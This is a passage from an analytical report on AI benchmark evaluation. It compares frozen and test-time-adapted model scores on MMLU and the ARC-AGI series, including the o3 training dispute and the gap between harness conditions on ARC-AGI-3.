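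Unequal gains don't always change the ranking. Suppose each model closes a quarter of the distance between its frozen score and 100%. Model A rises from 42% to 56.5%, and model B rises from 50% to 62.5%. A gains 2 points more than B but still ranks below it. Two models can change places only if their gains depend on something other than the frozen score, or fall very steeply as that score rises.

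Preparation is one such factor. Let P be the score a model would get after full preparation and u the number of points it loses without it. The frozen score F is then P − u. If the update supplies all the missing preparation, the model gains u points and its adapted score is P. A model with P = 58 and u = 16 would then rise from 42 to 58, overtaking one with P = 55 and u = 5, which would rise from 50 to 55. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and at most 16.

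The amount of training can also decide which model wins. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on building a language model from scratch, describes a model's score after training on N units of data as

s = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀)

where b is the score at the first measurement, after N₀ units, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. If A starts higher but B improves faster, they tie at

N = N₀ · 10^[(b_A − b_B)/(k_B − k_A)]

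If model A starts at 50% and model B at 44%, and each tenfold increase in data adds 4 points to A's score and 8 to B's, B catches up at about 32 times the initial amount of data. Giving both models the same preparation could therefore favour either one, depending on how much the evaluator chooses.

Reversals do occur in practice, although some are too small to trust. In *No Second Run*, the developers saved 23 versions of their model during pre-training and briefly fine-tuned each one. In one group of 13, the version that ranked first before fine-tuning ranked third afterwards, and the version that had ranked sixth came first. But those two versions were only 0.65 points apart before fine-tuning and 0.61 points apart afterwards, when they were tested on different benchmarks. The developers also fine-tuned each version only once.

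*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a larger difference. After the same training in mathematics, a version of a model pre-trained on 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while a later version pre-trained on 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. Model size isn't a reliable guide either. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Qwen model with 4 billion weights outperformed an older one with 7 billion after reinforcement learning.

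Rankings seem more likely to hold despite unequal preparation when the gaps between models are large. In *Before They Can Solve* (2026), three base models received identical fine-tuning and then tried to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, scoring 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. The versions that their developers had fine-tuned and released ranked in the same order, at 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. This is limited evidence, though, because it covers only three models, with gaps of at least 8 points.

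Two models with the same average gain may improve on different problems. Duan (2026, *What Will Post-Training Fix?*) examined 18 training runs from two base models. Runs from the same base model largely improved on the same rarely solved mathematics problems, but the correlation between the two base models' gains was only 0.25. The selection of problems can therefore change a ranking even if the training stays the same.

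### Closed models, training data and everyday use

An outside evaluator often can't fine-tune a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights private. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is the provider's fault and that train-before-test gives companies a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be a good argument for changing the industry, but it doesn't help someone who has to rank closed models now. Putting five solved examples in every model's prompt is a partial substitute. It raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from train-before-test.

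Li and colleagues predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning without training it. They give a base model two answers to a question, one that meets every criterion on a list and one that breaks some of them, and check which answer the model assigns a higher probability. The share of cases in which the better answer got the higher probability had a correlation of about 0.9 with the performance of the fine-tuned versions. The method takes much less compute than fine-tuning every candidate, but it needs access to the model's probabilities. The researchers also designed it for base models, which companies with closed products rarely offer.

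Dependence on training data is a more serious problem for scores than for rankings. Wang and Heckel's spread of 16 points came from training one model on different datasets, whereas train-before-test trains every model on the same dataset. *OpenDataArena* (2025) fine-tuned three base models on many datasets, and the models' median scores generally stayed in the same order. But results varied widely in mathematics and code, especially for Llama 3.1, so a ranking from a single dataset could easily mislead. Repeating the comparison with a second dataset would show whether the order holds.

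Training two models on the same data also doesn't guarantee equal preparation. A model that has already trained on a public dataset learns less from seeing it again, which is fine if more practice wouldn't have helped it. But if both models could still improve with practice, the one that had more practice beforehand keeps part of its advantage.

Finally, an adapted score may describe a model that no customer receives. Zhang writes in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a blog post on the method, that frozen rankings suit people who will use a model as it is, while train-before-test suits those who will fine-tune it on new data. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot should care about its frozen score, even if a rival would score higher after a week of training. If a product updates its weights during use, neither ranking is quite right, and the buyer needs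 scores from the product's own update procedure.

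## Test-time training entries on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI, formerly called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is the set of grid puzzles on which Akyürek and colleagues tested their method. Since 2023, teams have entered systems that train on each puzzle before answering it, and commercial models with frozen weights are tested on the same benchmark. The two kinds of system are often listed together by score, although they also differ in size, budget and preparation.

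### Why the puzzles invite training

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it already has. Its puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. Solvers need only basic notions such as objects, shapes and simple arithmetic.

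ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles. Anyone can download the 400 training puzzles, which are fairly easy, and the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps the other 200 hidden. It uses 100 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet. The companies' servers receive these questions, so some may leak. The last 100, the private set, are for contest entries that run offline. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format, with 120 in each hidden set.

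Each puzzle comes with its own small training set, typically three pairs, because its demonstrations are solved examples of the same rule the system has to apply.

Chollet and colleagues argue that ARC requires adaptation during the test, because a frozen network can only relate a new situation to those in its training data. As evidence, they report that no system that predicted the output grid directly with static weights had scored above 11%, while the best systems with test-time training had passed 50%. The 11% maximum can't apply to every frozen model, since the same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% and OpenAI's o1-preview at 18% on the semi-private set. The figure presumably describes the much smaller models in the offline contest. Frozen commercial models have since scored far higher, so the argument applies at most to small models of that period.

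### The 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize 2024 ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each entry had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, about $10 of computing, to solve the private puzzles without internet access. A second leaderboard let entrants spend up to $10,000 on commercial models and scored their entries on the semi-private set.

MindsAI, the team that pioneered test-time training on ARC, had the top contest score of 55.5% but could not win a prize because it kept its code private. The ARChitects, whose system also trained on each puzzle, won first prize. Two teams tied at 40%, and one of them used a brute-force search through small programs. The table shows some of these results alongside the second leaderboard.

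| System | Weights during the test | Hidden puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects | Updated | 53.5% (private) | 72.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues, with a Cornell team | Updated | 47.5% (semi-private) | 62.8% |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing programs | Frozen | 53.6% (semi-private) | 58.5% |
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o writing programs | Frozen | 43% (semi-private) | 42% |
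| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | Frozen | 14% (semi-private) | 21% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | Frozen | 5% (semi-private) | 9% |

Without changing any weights, Jeremy Berman's entry did as well as the best test-time training. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Berman had Claude write Python functions to transform the grids, ran them on the demonstrations, and asked for variations on the most successful ones, generating up to 500 functions per puzzle. This raised Claude's score by about 40 points. Akyürek and colleagues' full procedure raised their 8-billion-weight model's score by 29 points on the public puzzles. The two gains don't show which method is better, because Berman used a commercial model and had up to a thousand times the contest budget. But Berman's result shows that a frozen model could score above 50% if the system used enough computation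 on each puzzle.

It is harder to tell how much the updates raised the adapted entries' scores. ARC Prize says the method of Akyürek and colleagues improved scores sixfold over fine-tuned models. That matches the result for their smallest model, which started from a very low score. Their 8-billion-weight model improved about 2.6-fold, and that figure includes the effect of voting.

The entry that scored 47.5% used other methods besides test-time training. The MIT group worked with researchers at Cornell, who had combined models that predict the output grid with models that write programs. The entry also benefited from training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles. On the public puzzles, the MIT method reached 53% with an 8-billion-weight model and the joint entry reached 62.8%, so some of the score probably came from the partnership. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entries using only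 grid prediction or only program-writing scored around 40%, and that all the top scores came from combining the two.

Both adapted entries in the table scored much lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones. The joint entry scored 15.3 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public set, and ARC Prize at the time treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The public puzzles are somewhat easier, but Berman's entry dropped only 4.9 points. Developers who tune a training procedure on the public puzzles, as Akyürek and colleagues did, can fit it to those puzzles even if the system resets its weights after each one.

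MindsAI trained its model on the public evaluation puzzles in advance. This is allowed, but it makes a score on those puzzles meaningless, so only scores on the hidden sets are informative for entries like this.

### From 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

Even the private set had become less reliable. Four contests had used the same 100 puzzles, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden answers. The newer contests therefore use both hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's 2026 rules page, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, scores on the semi-private set determine the standings during the contest, and scores on the private set determine the final result.

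NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, including its test-time training, and made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes the final system as an ensemble of a test-time-trained model and components based on TRM, a very small network.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes the top scores of both 2024 and 2025 to test-time training. A month earlier, ARC Prize had credited a combination of ordinary training, adaptation during the test and data augmentation. The broader explanation is easier to defend, because neither account gives either winner's score without the test-time updates. Adaptation could account for most of NVARC's 24 points or a modest part of them.

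Improvements unrelated to updating weights also mattered. The ARChitects sped up their method for scoring candidate answers almost sixfold. This let them check each candidate against 32 transformed versions of the puzzle instead of 8, which made the choice of answer more stable. The system reached 16.94% in the standings in August 2025. The team then switched to a different kind of language model.

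In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined NVARC's system with a program search that uses no neural network. The search alone solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score, but the winning score comes from the private set, so the search may have added more or less than 7.5 points.

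The 2026 results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, under the team name Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. All the winning systems run offline, and their code is public.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation in general, without describing Chen's method. A rise of 67 points in one year is far too large to be luck on 120 puzzles, but it shows little about how much test-time training contributed, because the models that entrants could start from had also improved. The code is public, so if Chen's system updates its weights, anyone with the hardware can measure the effect by switching the updates off and running the system again on the public puzzles.

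### The dispute over OpenAI's o3

On 20 December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outscored every contest entry. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, it scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set (about 300 puzzles).

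Nothing suggests that o3 changed its weights during the test, so these are frozen-model scores. The dispute is about its training before the test, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. Critics argued that practice on ARC puzzles gave o3 an unfair advantage over the earlier commercial models on the chart. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without this training and didn't know how much of the score came from ARC data.

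OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that nobody had fine-tuned the final model specifically for ARC. Chollet noted that the public training set is meant for training. Some critics remained suspicious because OpenAI's reply didn't clearly rule out reinforcement learning on the puzzles at an earlier stage.

The rules allowed the training. Contest entrants train on the same puzzles and often on hundreds of thousands of synthetic ones, so o3 was probably less prepared for ARC than the systems it beat in the contest. The critics' point holds for comparisons with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which, as far as anyone outside its developer knows, was not deliberately trained on ARC. Examples can teach a model a format even if they are a tiny fraction of its training data, and Wang and Heckel found that training on a single problem could teach a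 small model much of the format.

The public scores give no sign that o3 had memorised evaluation puzzles. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, lists 82.8% for the cheaper run on the public evaluation set and 91.5% for the more expensive one, both within 10 points of the semi-private scores. However, ARC Prize originally described the training data as 75% of the public training set, while its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* refers to 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Taken literally, the second description would mean 750 puzzles, including at least 350 from the public evaluation set, and the public scores would mean very little. The original wording is more specific and agrees with what OpenAI staff said, so it is probably correct.

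The model that OpenAI released in 2025 scored much lower. In the same analysis, ARC Prize reports scores of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI said that it had not trained this version directly on ARC, though the training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% can't be attributed to the ARC training alone. OpenAI also gave the released model less computation for each answer, added the ability to read images, and fine-tuned it for chat and other products. Any of these changes could have affected the score. Only OpenAI could isolate the effect of the training, by comparing two versions of the preview on the same budget, one trained with the 300 puzzles and one without.

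### Small networks that learn only ARC

Other entrants use no general pre-training. The simplest case is CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights that Chollet and colleagues describe in their account of the 2025 contest. It starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The training searches for a short description of the puzzle, on the principle that a short description that still reproduces the demonstrations has probably captured the rule. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

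The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which builds on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 7 million weights and improves a provisional answer in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the model won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. The model trains on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden, and learns a separate set of numbers to identify each puzzle. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its network, also trained only on ARC data, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training.

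Adaptation gain isn't a useful measure for such systems. CompressARC has random weights before it trains and would score about zero, so its gain is its whole score. Vakde's network has no identifying numbers for a puzzle it hasn't trained on, so it can't meaningfully take the test frozen. Neither score measures how much an update adds to an already capable model.

Vakde's network can also use what it learns from one puzzle to help solve another. CompressARC, which learns each puzzle separately, scores 24 points lower on ARC-AGI-1. Learning across puzzles may explain some of the difference, but the two networks differ in many other ways. Training Vakde's network on each evaluation puzzle alone and comparing the scores would better isolate the effect.

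People disagree about whether these results belong next to those of general models. Supporters of including them can fairly say that the networks use only information that every test-taker gets, and that learning a new rule from three examples is what Chollet designed the benchmark to measure. By that standard, a network that reaches 45% with 7 million weights is one of the benchmark's most interesting results and belongs on the chart.

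The objection is that people usually care about an ARC score as evidence of something broader. The released o3 scored 41% to 53% on ARC-AGI-1, similar to TRM's score, but o3 can also write a legal letter or fix a program. Somebody would have to design different training for TRM to do any other task. The designers also supply knowledge about the puzzles. Vakde's network, for example, has a built-in way of representing positions in a pair of two-dimensional grids.

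Hu and colleagues describe their result as competitive with leading language models and close to average human performance. The chart at the top of Vakde's post, by contrast, includes only systems with similar test-time training, though Vakde writes above it that the network beats many language models. This narrower chart is the better basis for judging the method. Comparing the networks with general models is useful for judging how little computation or data a system needs to learn ARC's rules, but it gives almost no evidence about which system reasons better on other tasks.

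Small networks score about a fifth or a sixth as high on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, as on ARC-AGI-1. General models of the same period also did worse on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 3%. Small networks have since improved. By December 2026, according to Faisal, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, well above NVARC's winning score of the year before.

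### Contest systems and commercial models on one chart

ARC Prize plots scores against the cost of solving a puzzle, and puts contest entries and commercial models on the same chart. These are the main results for ARC-AGI-2 that ARC Prize published in December 2025:

| System | Weights during the test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Updated | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frozen | 31% | $0.81 |
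| Claude Opus 4.5 | Frozen | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from the company Poetiq | Frozen | 54% | About $30 |

The case for a shared chart is that a score means little without its budget. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that a system that searches for answers can always score higher with more computation, so a score reflects both the approach and the budget. They estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. A chart that includes costs shows why NVARC's 24% for 20 cents is an achievement, even though Opus 4.5 scored higher at 11 times the price.

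The comparison is easy to misuse if the costs are left out. NVIDIA announced that its fine-tuned model, with 4 billion weights, had outperformed far larger and more expensive models on the same benchmark. NVARC did score higher than some, including the released o3, but lower than the best commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5.

Cost per puzzle also leaves out preparation. If a team spends P dollars preparing a system, and the system then solves puzzles at c dollars each, the full cost per puzzle over n puzzles is

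c + P/n

If a team spends $10,000 on synthetic puzzles and training, and the system then runs at $0.20 per puzzle, the full cost over the 240 hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 is about $42 each, more than Poetiq's cost per puzzle. Over a million puzzles, it would be $0.21 each. Commercial models cost far more to train, but their developers spread that cost over a large amount of other work, while a contest entry's preparation is useful only for ARC.

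The prices also include different things. For commercial models, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* uses the retail price, which includes any profit the company makes, while a contest entry's price is the cost of running the hardware. A contest system usually appears as a single point because its designers built it for one time limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes plotting reasoning models as lines, with a point for each reasoning setting. Readers can therefore see what Opus gains from a bigger budget but not what NVARC would score at $2.20 per puzzle. That comparison would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the contest limit.

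Commercial models may also have trained on a lot of ARC data, but their preparation, unlike NVARC's, was not public. During ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in the grids by their correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training. They believe this helps models on the benchmark but can't say by how much, or whether the developers intended it.

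### How the leaderboards separate these systems

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* links to a Verified list, a Community list and separate Kaggle standings for each contest. The Verified list is mainly for commercial models whose providers earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with many customers have less reason to build a model just for ARC. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, these models receive a puzzle and return a grid, without tools or a harness. Outside systems usually go on the Community list, where ARC Prize reviews them lightly but doesn't normally check their scores.

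An exceptional open-source entry can move to the Verified list. ARC Prize audits its code and runs it on the semi-private puzzles, with a limit of 12 hours and $10,000. These limits apply only to the test, so entrants may spend any amount on earlier training. The Verified chart distinguishes reasoning systems, base language models and Kaggle systems. In late 2025 ARC Prize added a category for model refinements, which are harnesses built around a commercial model, such as Poetiq's.

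These categories show who built a system and roughly how it works, but not whether its weights changed. "Kaggle system" covers NVARC, which trained on every puzzle, but would also cover a brute-force search with no weights. The chart gives no frozen scores for the adapted systems, so readers can't use it to calculate how much adaptation improved them. It also has no category for prior training on ARC puzzles. The o3 preview was labeled "tuned" because OpenAI disclosed its training, and a company that didn't disclose this would have avoided the label.

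Contest entries and commercial models are also scored on different hidden puzzles. A contest's final scores come from the private set, which ARC Prize can't send to a commercial provider without exposing it. Chollet and colleagues noted that the sets of ARC-AGI-1 might not be equally difficult. The sets of ARC-AGI-2 are more closely matched, but a gap of 2 or 3 points between a contest entry and a commercial model is still too small to interpret.

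To guard against overfitting, ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. This rule would catch a system as badly overfitted as the 2024 entries seem to have been, but it could also reject many sound ones. If a system without overfitting would solve half of all such puzzles in the long run, the standard error of its score on 120 semi-private puzzles is about 4.6 points. Its score would therefore be more than 3 points from its true level about half the time, even before counting luck on the public set. Training during the test adds further randomness to the score, and ARC Prize runs each system only once.

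## Two scores for one set of frozen weights on ARC-AGI-3

On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a commercial model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, so it needs no memory between requests. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of games that take many moves. A model with frozen weights can learn a game's rules while playing, but only if the harness keeps what it has worked out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights.

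### How the games work

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each turn, the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules the player discovered earlier. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps 55 semi-private and 55 private.

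The score depends on the number of actions, and thinking is free. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human player gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the last two levels of a five-level game contribute 60% of its score. Forgetting is therefore expensive. A model that no longer knows what a key does has to spend actions finding out again, often on the levels that matter most.

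### What each harness remembers

A reasoning model writes private reasoning before its visible reply. ARC Prize's standard harness carries only the reply forward, so any reasoning the model doesn't note there is lost, and its instructions to the model include this fact. Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, which it used to record details such as the order in which to extend and shorten the coloured parts of a mechanism.

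The notes can also be lost, because the harness drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even at one character per cell, a grid takes 4,096 characters, so the history holds at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose the start of that level before finishing it.

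The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also replaces the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI tested these features in July 2026 because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. That seemed odd for a model that had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that it was working out the game from scratch before every move.

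OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Its harness also measured the history limit in tokens instead of characters, but this probably made little difference, because most of the text is grids, in which each character is one token.

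An outside group raised Sol's score on the same 25 games to 95.35%. Its paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), describes a harness in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against its past moves and uses it to plan. The games have 183 levels, according to the group's later paper, *Schema* (2026). The group used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the score. Public games are also a weak test of a harness, since ARC Prize has released one that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Even so, Sol's frozen weights have now scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same games.

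### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
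| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The most quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points when both harnesses use maximum effort and 45.1 points when both use high effort. Effort changes the score greatly in the standard harness but barely in the adapter, where Astra scores 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

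Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may move some of that thinking into private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep. Each score comes from a single run, though, so some of the difference could be luck.

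### Why the better run was cheaper

Higher scores usually require more computation, but here remembering earlier reasoning reduced it. Suppose a model needs R tokens of reasoning to work out a game and r tokens to choose each move. Over n moves, a model that works out the game again before every move writes n(R + r) tokens, while one that keeps its reasoning writes R + nr. If R is 3,000, r is 500 and n is 60, the first model writes 210,000 tokens and the second 33,000.

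The real saving is smaller because good notes preserve some of the reasoning, and because a longer history gives the model more to read at each move. However, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that Astra reads, compared with $50 per million that it writes. ARC Prize compared 167 cases in which Astra had solved the same game at the same effort level with both harnesses. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in total and was about 3.7 times as fast.

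Those 167 cases leave out the games that Astra failed in the standard harness, and those games probably added a lot to the total cost. ARC Prize lets a model take up to five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a stuck model can go on for a long time. This may also be why more reasoning per move generally made the runs cheaper.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues that a shared minimal interface allows models from different companies to be compared consistently. Every model gets the same instructions and no added tools, and the harness provides all the information needed to solve the games. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to manage with its own notes.

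Its early tests gave it good reason to distrust harnesses built for the benchmark. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A score from such a harness partly measures how well its designers anticipated the games. That objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning or compaction, which contain no knowledge of ARC. François Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them.

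OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models in a condition they were not built for. OpenAI trains them with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The adapter score is the better guide for people who use those products. A company whose software uses OpenAI's older interface, which OpenAI advises against, may get results closer to the standard score.

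A shared interface can also affect models unequally. When the harness discards private reasoning, a model that plans in private loses a lot, while one that tends to write its plans in the reply loses little. But if each company chooses its own settings, a lead may come from better memory software, and outsiders can't inspect the preserved reasoning. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but thought it acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize has since made it a rule to report the two conditions separately and label the harness for each result.

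Even the standard harness controls only what passes between the evaluator and the provider. Companies can add tools or memory inside their own service, where ARC Prize can't see them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from external harnesses will move into these services, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. So a feature now treated as part of the harness may later be treated as part of the model.

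### The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% in the same table row as Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. A footnote explains that Astra ran with two changed settings but doesn't mention that the other two models ran without them. The comparison with Sol spread widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces it and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage repeated it. Willison gave both of Astra's scores with their harnesses and costs.

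Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% both come from the standard harness at maximum effort, so Astra leads by 54.9 points under the same conditions. The other 37.2 points of its apparent 92.1-point lead come from changing Astra's harness and effort level. A 54.9-point improvement is still very large for two models released less than two months apart.

The Next Web's headline errs in the other direction by overstating the harness's role. Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings in OpenAI's July experiment, so the harness alone does not produce 99.9%. The two scores come from different games, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 60 points. Astra's score depended on both its own abilities and a harness that let it use them.

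The July result caused similar confusion. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, and Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the standard harness. The difference in games is hard to correct for because ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder.

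### An order that depends on the harness

By December 2026, several models had scores from both harnesses. Most of these scores come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score, since the model's standard score is much lower.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 points |
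| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 points |

Astra leads by 2.3 points with the adapter, and Fable leads by 10.9 points with the standard harness. Fable's lead is more convincing because it equals six of the 55 games, while Astra's equals little more than one, which could easily be luck in a single run. With adapters, all three models are so close to the maximum that the test can barely separate them. Fable and Argon are almost tied with adapters but 31 points apart with the standard harness.

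Comparing scores across the columns would let either company claim a large win. Astra's 100% is 18.8 points above Fable's standard score, and Fable's 97.7% is 27.4 points above Astra's. ARC Prize's results list makes this mistake easy, because it puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard harness in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100% from the adapter. The winning score in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, 72.56% by the team Tufa Labs, also shouldn't be ranked against Astra's 70.3% and Fable's 81.2%, because the contest uses the private games.

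### What follows for weight updates

Nothing suggests that any of these commercial models changed its weights during a game, so all their scores are frozen scores. To measure the gain from adaptation, an evaluator therefore has to keep both the harness and the starting weights the same. Suppose a team trained GPT-6 Astra on its own moves during each game, in a harness that preserves its reasoning, and reached 99%. The training would have added less than half a point, because the frozen model already scores 98.6% with the adapter at the same effort. Comparing the result with 62.7% instead would make the gain look like 36 points.

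A compute-matched control would not reveal this error. The adapter used fewer tokens than the standard harness, so a frozen model could have a larger token budget and still do worse because it kept losing earlier information. The control needs the same memory as the adapted system and at least as much compute.

The results don't show that good text memory makes weight updates unnecessary. ARC Prize designed the games so that people can finish them in about 20 minutes, and a preserved history can hold most of what a player learns in that time. Months of work on one company's software would require many rounds of compaction, and OpenAI acknowledges in its Astra announcement that each round can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. Weight updates might retain those details better or worse than a summary does. Testing this would require much longer tasks, on which a frozen model with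 its best memory still has room to improve.

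## Converting scores between frozen and adapted conditions

In the worked example at the start, model B scored 50% frozen and nobody had tried adapting it. Adapted scores are often missing for closed models, but a formula can give a rough estimate from the frozen score. Testing organisations have used such formulas for about a century to compare people who took different exams, or the same exam under different conditions. There are good reasons, however, not to treat the estimate as a test result.

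### Equating, linking and prediction

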